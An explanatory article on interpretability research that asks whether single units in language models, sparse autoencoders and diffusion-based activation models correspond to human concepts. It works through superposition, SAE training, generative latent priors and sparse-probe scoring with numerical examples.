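# Whether single units in learned models of neural activations match single human concepts

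## What it means for a unit to match a concept

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes on them to predict what comes next. To work out what these numbers represent, some interpretability researchers train a second neural network on them, hoping that each part of it will represent something a person can name, such as French text or baseball. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic data by removing noise. They report that its neurons "increasingly isolate concepts into individual units" as its loss (roughly, its error in removing noise) falls.

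If that is right, researchers could get more readable units just by training the second network longer or making it bigger. But "isolate" can mean several things, and some are much harder to show than others.

The network under study is the host model, and a network that researchers train on its internal numbers is an activation model. A unit is any single number that one can read off either network for a given input. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and label as present or absent. Tests that rely on human labels need this narrow definition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable piece of information that one can identify across contexts, even if people have no word for it.

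### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a series of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream.

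Suppose a model represents each token with four numbers, and the token "bank" enters a layer as (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.0). Attention adds (0.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0), which carries information from the nearby word "river", and the result is (0.2, −0.6, 0.6, 0.0). The MLP then adds (0.3, 0.0, −0.6, 1.0), and the token leaves the layer as (0.5, −0.6, 0.0, 1.0). This final vector is an activation. Real activations are longer. Luo and colleagues studied two host models, Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers per token respectively. The training data for the diffusion models was one billion such vectors from a middle layer of the host.

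Each neuron in the MLP multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, a neuron with weights (1, 0, 2, −1) and a constant of −1 that receives (0.2, −0.6, 0.6, 0.0) outputs 0.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.4.

Neurons differ from coordinates of the residual stream in how they can be transformed. If someone rotates every vector in the residual stream and changes the surrounding weights to compensate, the model produces exactly the same text, but every coordinate now holds a different mixture. There is therefore little reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something in particular. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that neurons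 form a "privileged basis" and reserves the word "neuron" for units of that kind. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it. The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues takes in vectors without a privileged basis and passes them through its own MLP blocks, whose units do form one. These internal units are called meta-neurons.

### Why one neuron often responds to several things

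Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to more than one. Some neurons appear to be monosemantic, but many are clearly polysemantic. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an older image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

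A polysemantic neuron can easily pass for a monosemantic one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart. They found many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound phrase from phrases containing only one of its words. But when they tested those neurons on a much wider body of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Someone who looked only at the twenty inputs that activate this neuron most would miss nearly all of this variety.

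In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that reproduce how a Llama model matches verbs to their subjects. A set of about 200 MLP neurons came very close to the full model's behaviour, and it was about as small as a set built from the units of a sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of activation model. This is good evidence that neurons are useful for tracing a computation, but weaker evidence that each neuron matches a single concept, because 200 neurons can do a job together while each of them also does other jobs.

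### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions.

For example, suppose three features (French text, baseball and computer code) share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products.

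| Present in the text | Vector | French readout | Baseball readout | Code readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Baseball | (−0.97, 0.26) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Code | (0.26, −0.97) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and baseball | (−0.26, 0.97) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its readout is 1 and the false readings are negative, so a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. Three features then fit into two dimensions without error. When French and baseball occur together, both readouts drop to one half. When all three features occur, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as for a text with none of them. So the arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together, which is plausible for text because most properties are absent most of the time.

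Unlike the readouts, both single coordinates are polysemantic, even though each feature has its own direction. The first coordinate is positive for French and for code, and the second is positive for French and for baseball.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned arrangements like this. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in, and varied how rare the features were. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially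 with the number of dimensions.

It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many other things, some of them more strongly. The sum of the three neurons' activations, however, separates the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word pairs they observed. Superposition predicts this result, but Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features.

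Concepts may lie along directions that cut across neurons. Those directions aren't known in advance, so researchers began training a second network on the activations to find them. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of many, so it assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions. The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues, which they call a generative latent prior (GLP), drops that assumption and learns what realistic activations look like. Its training doesn't reward its units, called meta-neurons, for matching human concepts, so it would be notable if many of them did.

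### Four claims in one word

Suppose a researcher says that a unit matches the concept "French text". The researcher could mean any of four things.

The most modest is detection: the unit's value is reliably higher on French text than on other text. There is an exact way to put this. Draw one French example and one non-French example at random, and ask how often the French one has the higher value. That chance is the AUC, a standard score for classifiers, and it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. (A unit that is reliably lower on French would serve as well, with the sign flipped.)

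A unit that detects a concept may also respond to other things, as the "prime factors" neuron shows. Exclusivity is the separate claim that the unit responds to little besides the concept. For a French unit, this means that the text is usually French when the unit is active. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would do well on exclusivity but badly on detection, because it would miss most French words.

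Exclusivity is very hard to establish. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on French and little else, apart from things like French names in other languages. They think it is probably monosemantic but do not say so definitively. Proving it would require defining what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

A unit is sufficient for a concept if no other unit is needed to detect it. A classifier that can use every unit then does no better at spotting French than one that uses this unit alone. The three "social security" neurons are not sufficient individually, because detecting the concept takes their sum. Even when a unit is sufficient, the same information can also exist elsewhere. Luo and colleagues report that the concepts they tested are also present in the host's raw activations, spread over many coordinates, and that a classifier using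 all of those coordinates does about as well as one using all the meta-neurons. The GLP can therefore help by concentrating this information in one number instead of many.

The last claim is that the unit controls the concept in the model's output. Raising a unit for French should make the output more French, and suppressing it should make the French worse. A unit that detects a concept well can still fail to control it. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, studied a host model that processes protein sequences instead of text. They took the SAE unit that best identified zinc fingers, a common structural motif, and fixed its value while the model generated new sequences. The unit was their strongest detector, with an F1 score of 0.907 (F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). None of the generated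 proteins contained a zinc finger, although a finer-grained score did move in that direction.

The French neuron does better on control, at least in a small model. In the smallest Pythia model, setting it to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

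Writers do not always make the same claims when they call a unit monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, which combines detection and exclusivity. Barez and colleagues also include control. Their example is a neuron for "blue" that activates strongly on the word, stays close to zero otherwise, and can shift the output towards blue things when manipulated.

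Luo and colleagues support their opening claim mainly with single-unit probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from the value of one unit. A high score shows detection, at least on the labelled test examples. Comparing it with the score of a dense probe, which may use every unit, also tests part of sufficiency by showing how much the single unit leaves out. The score cannot establish exclusivity, because it reflects only the texts chosen for the dataset. It also cannot show control, because a probe never changes the unit. The probe scores alone therefore don't justify the word "isolate".

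### The sentiment neuron

The idea of finding a concept in a single unit predates both kinds of activation model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. It processed text one byte at a time (one character, in English) and carried forward a state of 4,096 units. It was trained only to predict the next byte.

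To see what the state contained, they trained a classifier on it to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a test set of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value and generated text, the model mostly produced reviews of the corresponding kind, though some of the negative ones contained cheerful sentences.

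By the standards above, this is strong evidence for detection and fair evidence for control. The unit alone scores almost as well as all the units together, which supports sufficiency. The film-review scores provide little evidence about exclusivity, because they cannot show what the unit does on other kinds of text. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, made a stronger claim, that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

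The sentiment neuron was nearly enough by itself to classify sentiment, but the network also held the same information in many other neurons. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, while accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review sentences, rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also drew 100 neurons at random, 1,000 times, and in more than half of the draws those neurons classified the Treebank sentences more accurately than the sentiment neuron did.

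They also doubted the label "sentiment." When they added "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The state that the classifier relied on seems to have tracked the tone of the last few words at least as much as the opinion expressed in the whole text, and in ordinary reviews the two usually agree.

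## Choosing the activation model and its units

Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit inside the host model, without training a second network. Every coordinate of the residual stream and every MLP neuron is a unit that can be read in this way. An activation model adds new units. Luo and colleagues compare four kinds of unit: residual coordinates and MLP neurons from the host, latents from an SAE, and meta-neurons from a GLP. Training pushes an SAE latent towards zero on most inputs, while a meta-neuron is an intermediate result in a calculation that removes noise.

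### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list of latents h, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. In the standard design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing more than 200 SAEs, each is a single layer:

Encoder: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

Decoder: x̂ = W_D h + b_D

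Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. Each column of W_D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents, where λ is a constant that the researcher picks. Training keeps the columns of W_D at a fixed length, because otherwise tiny latents and very long columns would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

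In the earlier example, French, baseball and code share two dimensions. An SAE could have three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are the three feature directions, with all constants at zero. On a French text, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the latents are (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. On a French text about baseball, the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct two latents are active, but the reconstruction is half as long as it should be, so the squared error is 0.25.

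The penalty distorts even the easy case. If the French latent drops from 1 to 1 − s, the squared error rises by s² and the penalty falls by λs, so the loss is lowest at s = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent settles at 0.9 instead of 1. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids this shrinkage with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents for each activation, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. Its training penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. The version of the Matryoshka SAE that Karvonen and colleagues tested keeps only the largest latents across a whole batch of activations. It also has to reconstruct each activation from nested subsets of its latents, starting with a small one.

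Anyone who scores a latent also has to choose whether to use its value before or after this sparsity step. Gao and colleagues fit their single-unit probes to the value before it. TopK sets a latent to zero whether it falls just short of the top k or far short. Two examples with a value of zero are tied, and a tie counts as half a success in the AUC.

All these variants keep the SAE's basic assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions. They differ only in how they limit the number of directions.

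### Training a generative latent prior

Luo and colleagues train a GLP by flow matching, a form of diffusion with a particularly simple recipe.

Training begins by standardising the activation: for each coordinate, subtract the average over the training data and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result z_0. Next, draw a vector of random noise of the same length from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a noise level t at random between 0 and 1. Then mix the two:

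z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + t·noise

The network is trained to predict noise − z_0 from z_t and t. The loss is the mean squared error of that prediction.

Suppose the standardised activation has only two coordinates, (1.0, −0.5), the noise is (0.4, 1.2) and t is 0.1. The network then receives (0.94, −0.33) and the correct answer is (−0.6, 1.7). If it predicts (−0.5, 1.5), the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04 and the loss is 0.025.

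The target, noise − z_0, is the velocity at which z_t moves along the straight line from the activation to the noise as t increases. By the mixing formula, it equals (z_t − z_0)/t. The network already has z_t and t, so it only has to estimate the clean activation, z_0. Many activations could have produced the same noisy vector, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. A network can get close to that average only if it captures which activations the host produces.

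The main reason to expect concepts inside a GLP is that they help it remove noise. If half of a vector is noise, detecting that the vector comes from a text about baseball narrows down what the other half could be. A well-trained GLP should therefore compute something related to baseball, but the loss doesn't require it to keep the result in one unit.

The network is a stack of MLP blocks modeled on Llama 3, and each block adds its output to a running vector. It has no attention because the GLP handles each token's activation separately. Luo and colleagues trained GLPs on single layers, layer 7 for the smaller Llama and layer 15 for the larger. The longest run took 5.6 days on one GPU. They also trained one GLP on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama, with the layer's position as an extra input.

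Hinjos and Urcelay use the same objective and kind of block for their protein model, so the same definition of a meta-neuron applies.

### Reading a meta-neuron

Inside each block, every unit has two lists of weights, w1 and w2. If z is the vector that enters the block's MLP, the meta-neuron's value is

SiLU(w1·z) × (w2·z)

where the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. SiLU(a) is a/(1 + e^(−a)), a smooth version of ReLU that is close to a when a is large and close to zero when a is very negative. The SiLU part works as a gate on the other part. The noise level also enters here, because the network multiplies w1·z by a factor that depends on t before it applies SiLU.

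Leaving that factor aside, if w1·z = 2 and w2·z = 1.5, the gate is 1.76 and the meta-neuron's value is 2.64. If w1·z is −2 instead, the gate nearly closes and the value is −0.36. If w1·z is 2 and w2·z is −1.5, the value is −2.64. So a meta-neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas an SAE latent can't be negative after its ReLU. A meta-neuron could respond to one concept at the top of its range and to an unrelated one at the bottom, and a list of the texts on which its value is highest would show only the first concept.

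Llama's own MLP neurons are computed with the same formula as the meta-neurons. So if meta-neurons match concepts better, the difference would have to come from what the GLP learned or from how many meta-neurons there are to choose from.

To read the meta-neurons for an activation, one standardises it, mixes in noise at a chosen level t, runs the GLP once and records the products in every block. Only generating new activations requires removing the noise step by step. The noise is needed because the GLP was trained on noisy inputs, so a clean activation paired with a high t would be unlike anything in its training data. Each new draw of noise gives slightly different values for the same activation.

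At t = 0.1 the input is nine parts activation to one part noise, and at t = 0.5 the two are equal. More noise hides details that the host stores in a few coordinates, but leaves patterns spread over many coordinates readable. Suppose a concept raises 400 standardised coordinates by 0.25 each. At t = 0.5 each coordinate rises by only 0.125, while its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single coordinate reveals little. But if a unit adds up all 400, the sum rises by 50 and its noise has a standard deviation of 10. At t = 0.1 the sum rises by 90 and the standard deviation is 2.

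Luo and colleagues used a noise level of t = 0.1 to compare meta-neurons with other units, but t = 0.5 to compare GLPs of different sizes, because the trend was clearest there. They suggest that noisier inputs are harder for a GLP to process and so better reveal differences in quality between GLPs. That is plausible, but their two main probing results therefore come from different noise levels, and a unit that detects a concept well at one level may not be the best one at the other.

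The direction of t is only a convention. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar flow model of activations that also takes a text description as input, but uses t = 1 for the clean activation and t = 0 for pure noise. A noise level of 0.1 in Luo and colleagues' notation would be t = 0.9 in *UniSteer*.

### Why units might line up with concepts at all

A nonlinear function gives neurons the privileged basis that Elhage and colleagues describe. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the neurons' axes are not interchangeable with others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that the two rotations would cancel in a network without the nonlinearity.

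A sparsity penalty singles out axes in a more targeted way. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but their L1 penalties are 1 and 1.42. SAE training therefore favours directions that can describe a typical activation with few latents. If most texts contain only a few of the concepts people care about, and each concept has its own direction in the host, the directions SAE training favours should often be the concept directions.

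A GLP has no such penalty, so its axes are special only because of the SiLU gate and the product.

Nothing comparable in the design fixes the axes of the residual stream. Llama normalises the residual stream before each part of a layer by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026) uses this to show that one can rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the input embeddings to the output, without changing the function. If a rotation Q turns the activation h into hQ, replacing the next weight matrix W with QᵀW cancels the rotation, because Qᵀ reverses Q and so hQQᵀW = hW. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) includes a numerical check of this, in which the outputs agreed to about 14 decimal places. It names normalisation as the only obstacle. Normalisation is usually an obstacle because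 its layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which one has to fold into the next weights before rotating.

Trained networks don't always fit this argument. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that preferred axes emerge in the residual stream in practice. It cites an explanation that attributes them to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so doesn't treat all rotations alike. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), however, finds preferred axes in the attention and MLP branches of transformers but not in the residual stream.

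*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers with the same architecture from separate training runs. An SAE from one run did worse than a constant guess on the activations of another. It worked after a single rotation of the activations, explaining 85% to 99% of their variance in the Pythia-70m models. The rotation was statistically indistinguishable from a random one.

These findings are compatible because Adam could make a few coordinates behave unusually within one network without giving any coordinate the same meaning across networks. In a test of concepts, residual coordinates are best treated as a baseline that a useful activation model should beat.

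Other activation models can have preferred axes for only some of their units. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions and describes each region by a centre and a few directions of variation. The probability that an activation belongs to a given region is a natural unit to test, but the directions within a region are not, because standard factor analysis fits the data equally well after any rotation of them.

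### Why nothing guarantees it

Even if a unit's axis is special to the network, it may not be one that a person would pick. Disentanglement is the attempt to learn from unlabelled data a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that disentanglement is impossible in general without assumptions about both the learning method and the data.

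Their theorem supposes that at least two continuous, independent hidden factors generate the data. There are then infinitely many reversible ways to scramble the factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, but the joint distribution stays the same. Either set of factors could have generated the same data. Since the data alone don't determine which set is the real one, any representation learned only from the data will be scrambled relative to at least one of them.

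The simplest case has two independent factors, a and b, that both follow a standard normal distribution. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation. So (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also two independent standard normal factors, but each mixes a with b. For independent continuous factors with any other distributions, the proof first stretches or squeezes each one separately until it is normal, then rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, and finally undoes the stretching.

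This theorem doesn't prove that SAEs and GLPs can't work. Concepts in text violate both of its conditions on the factors: "French" is usually either present or absent, and a text about baseball is much more likely than average to be about sport. (Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for factors that aren't independent, but they don't prove it.) More importantly, the theorem is about learning without built-in preferences, and every real method has some. For example, independent component analysis, an older field, can recover the factors if the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that are not normally distributed. SAEs make a similar kind of assumption, that activations are sparse sums of directions.

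The theorem does rule out fit alone as an explanation for units matching concepts. If they do match, the explanation has to involve the sparsity penalty, the nonlinearity, the way training proceeds, or the structure of the activations themselves. For example, a GLP's diffusion loss depends only on the network's output, so two GLPs that produce the same output have the same loss, even if their individual units compute different things.

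Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models, using six disentanglement methods at six strengths each on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds per combination. The seed and the strength setting mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. The datasets were simple images, some of them just shapes on a plain background, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. But there too, someone has to check the units against labelled concepts, because the training loss doesn't show which models have good ones.

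Optimizing an SAE for sparsity can make its latents match human concepts less well. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE with one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig" must activate both whenever the text is about pigs. If the first latent instead covers all mammals except pigs, and the second adds the mammal direction along with the pig direction, the SAE reconstructs the activations just as well with one active latent. Karvonen and colleagues describe this problem, called feature absorption, and give the example of a latent for words starting with S that is active on 95% of such words but inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. Such a latent would still score well as a detector of words starting with S, even though it doesn't quite match that concept.

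Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case. An infinitely wide SAE that can use only one latent at a time could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would have no structure worth studying.

### How many units there are, and where the best ones sit

The four kinds of unit come in very different numbers. These are the counts for the two host models of Luo and colleagues:

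| Unit | What sets the number | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | Length of the activation | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| MLP neuron | Width of the MLP in one host layer | 8,192 | 14,336 |
| SAE latent | The SAE designer's choice | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Meta-neuron | Blocks × width of the MLP in each block | 24 × 8,192 = 196,608 | 6 × 16,384 = 98,304 |

The running vector inside a GLP is twice as long as the host's activation, and the MLP in each block is twice as wide as that vector. Each block therefore has four meta-neurons for every coordinate of the activation. Luo and colleagues chose a wide network because narrower ones generated poor activations in early experiments, not to provide a particular number of units to probe.

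The GLP has twelve times as many meta-neurons as the SAE has latents for Llama 1B, but a quarter fewer for Llama 8B. Any explanation of the GLP's scores based only on its having more units than the SAE would have to account for both hosts. Based on the widths Hinjos and Urcelay report, their 24-block GLPs have 30,720 meta-neurons for the smaller protein host and 122,880 for the larger one, compared with 10,240 latents in the SAE they use for comparison.

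Larger GLPs also have more meta-neurons. Luo and colleagues trained versions with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks for Llama 1B, which have 24,576, 49,152, 98,304 and 196,608 meta-neurons respectively. A larger GLP therefore fits better and gives a researcher more units to search, which matters when the score is that of the best unit found.

For SAEs, the nominal count of units can be much too high, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. A fair count would exclude these dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die when they took no precautions. With better initial weights and an extra loss term that makes dead latents activate again, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

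Luo and colleagues recorded which block of the GLP contained the highest-scoring meta-neuron for each of their concepts, and found it most often in the middle of the network. They note that the same is true of image diffusion models. One plausible reason is that the first blocks are still close to the noisy input and the last ones have to produce the velocity, which leaves the middle blocks to represent more abstract properties. However, they show this pattern only for the Llama 8B GLP, which has just six blocks.

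The two meta-neurons presented in detail both come from outside the middle blocks. The contradiction unit is in the fifth block and the baseball unit is in the first. The baseball unit has no earlier blocks to build on, so it is at most a gated product of two fairly direct readings of the noisy activation. At least for baseball, a deep network wasn't necessary.

The protein results also suggest that many of the GLP's best meta-neurons are fairly simple and mostly recombine directions that the SAE has already found. Hinjos and Urcelay tried to predict the value of each concept's best meta-neuron as a weighted sum of all the SAE's latents. For the median concept, this explained 76% of the variance with the smaller host and 73% with the larger one. The remaining quarter or so is either something the SAE misses or a nonlinear function of its latents.

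## Scoring a unit against a concept with a sparse probe

To find out whether any of these units detects a concept, researchers use a sparse probe, a simple classifier that may look at only k units, often just one. Gurnee and colleagues proposed the method for the neurons of language models in 2023, and Luo and colleagues use it to compare meta-neurons with other units. For a single unit, Luo and colleagues' version has six steps:

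1. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the host on each text and read every unit at a chosen token.
3. On the training set, rank the units by the gap between their average values on the two classes, and keep the top few hundred.
4. Fit a classifier to each unit on this shortlist separately.
5. Pick the unit with the highest AUC on the validation set.
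6. Report that unit's AUC on the test set.

### Labelled examples

The negative examples, which are texts without the concept, matter as much as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a unit that responds to politicians. If the negative examples are all names of people who aren't politicians, a unit that responds to anything political will score as well as one that responds only to politicians. If they are random tokens, a unit that responds to people in general will score nearly as well, because few random tokens refer to people. The negative examples should therefore include both political text that names no politician and names of people with other jobs.

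This problem can occur even when the score is very high. Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of scientific papers and found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

Wrong labels make good units score poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The majority verdict contradicted the label for 25% of them, while an earlier check with native speakers found 13%. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a unit that was active on exactly the ungrammatical sentences would have an AUC of only 0.75.

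### Where to read the unit

A unit has a value on every token of a text, but the label usually applies to the whole text. Luo and colleagues take each unit's value on the last token, as Kantamneni and colleagues do in their main experiments. In these host models, a token can draw information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token can reflect the entire text.

A unit may score well on a concept only because it responds to how the texts end. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks is to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. An SAE latent reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task even though it is active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

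Another option is to treat every token as a separate example. This suits properties of single tokens, such as being a verb, but it is a harsh test for properties of whole texts. Suppose a unit is active only on French nouns, and these make up one in five tokens of French text. The unit's activation is higher on a random French token than on a random non-French one a fifth of the time and equal otherwise, so the AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

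If we average the same unit over each text, every French text that contains a noun gets a higher value than every other text, and the AUC is 1. Averaging helps us detect units that respond only occasionally, but it also gives the French-noun unit the same score as a unit that responds to all French. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded their French neuron on every token.

The choice of which tokens to use can change which method looks best. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, probes on SAE latents beat probes on the raw activations in 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the probes on raw activations could also combine tokens. A comparison between kinds of unit is fair only if the probes on each kind can use the same tokens.

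### Shortlisting the units

Suppose a unit has values of 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.2 on four texts with the concept, and 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 on four texts without it. The averages are 1.225 and 0.375, so the gap is 0.85. Researchers rank units by the absolute size of this gap so that units with lower values on texts with the concept can also be shortlisted.

Computing the gap for every unit at once takes very little compute, but the gap depends on the unit's scale. A second unit might have values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the first four texts and 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0 on the others. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its gap is only 0.3, so it ranks below the first unit. It therefore helps to test every unit on a long shortlist instead of taking the one with the largest gap.

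Luo and colleagues keep a shortlist of 512 units. To check that this loses nothing, they fitted a classifier to every available unit, and the average AUC was the same to two decimal places. They report this check for residual coordinates and MLP neurons in both host models, but not for SAE latents or meta-neurons. The check therefore omits the cases where the shortlist is most selective, since 512 is a quarter of the residual coordinates in Llama 1B but only one in 384 of the meta-neurons in its largest GLP. If the shortlist misses good meta-neurons, the reported GLP scores are too low.

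### Fitting the classifier

The classifier is a logistic regression. It turns a unit's value x into an estimated probability that the concept is present:

1/(1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

Training sets the weight w and the constant b. For example, if w = 2 and b = −1.5, a reading of 1.0 becomes a probability of 0.62, and a reading of 0.9 becomes 0.57.

The formula keeps examples in the same order if w is positive and reverses the order if w is negative. Since the AUC depends only on the order, fitting a classifier to a single unit affects its AUC only by setting whether high or low values count as evidence for the concept. We should choose this direction using the training data. If we picked whichever direction worked better on the test data, no unit could score below 0.5, and useless units would score above 0.5 on average.

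Luo and colleagues add an L2 penalty, proportional to w², which keeps the weight from growing without limit when a unit separates the training examples perfectly. An L1 penalty could set w to exactly zero, in which case every text would get the same probability and the AUC would be 0.5. They tune the strength of the L2 penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on most of the training data and checking on the rest. The strength should not affect the AUC for a single unit, because the penalty changes the size of w but not its sign.

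This kind of single-unit probe misses any unit that responds to a concept with values at both ends of its range. If a meta-neuron's value is 2 on half of the baseball texts, −2 on the other half and 0 on all other texts, its gap is zero and its AUC is 0.5, although its distance from zero identifies baseball perfectly. SAE latents can't show this pattern because they are never negative.

### Picking a winner and reporting its score

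The AUC of the first unit above is calculated by comparing each of its four positive readings with each of its four negative ones, which makes 16 pairs. The readings 2.1 and 1.7 are higher than all four negatives, 0.9 is higher than three of them, and 0.2 is higher than two. The positive reading is higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

With so few examples, picking the best of many units would be meaningless. A unit unrelated to the concept puts the eight texts in a random order. The four positives can be placed in 70 equally likely ways, and in two of them the positives are all at the top or all at the bottom. So among 512 such units, we should expect about 15 to separate the classes perfectly.

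This becomes far less likely with more examples, but the best of many units still tends to look better than it is on the data used to select it. The unit is therefore chosen on a validation set, and a separate test set that was not used in the choice gives an unbiased estimate of how well the unit does.

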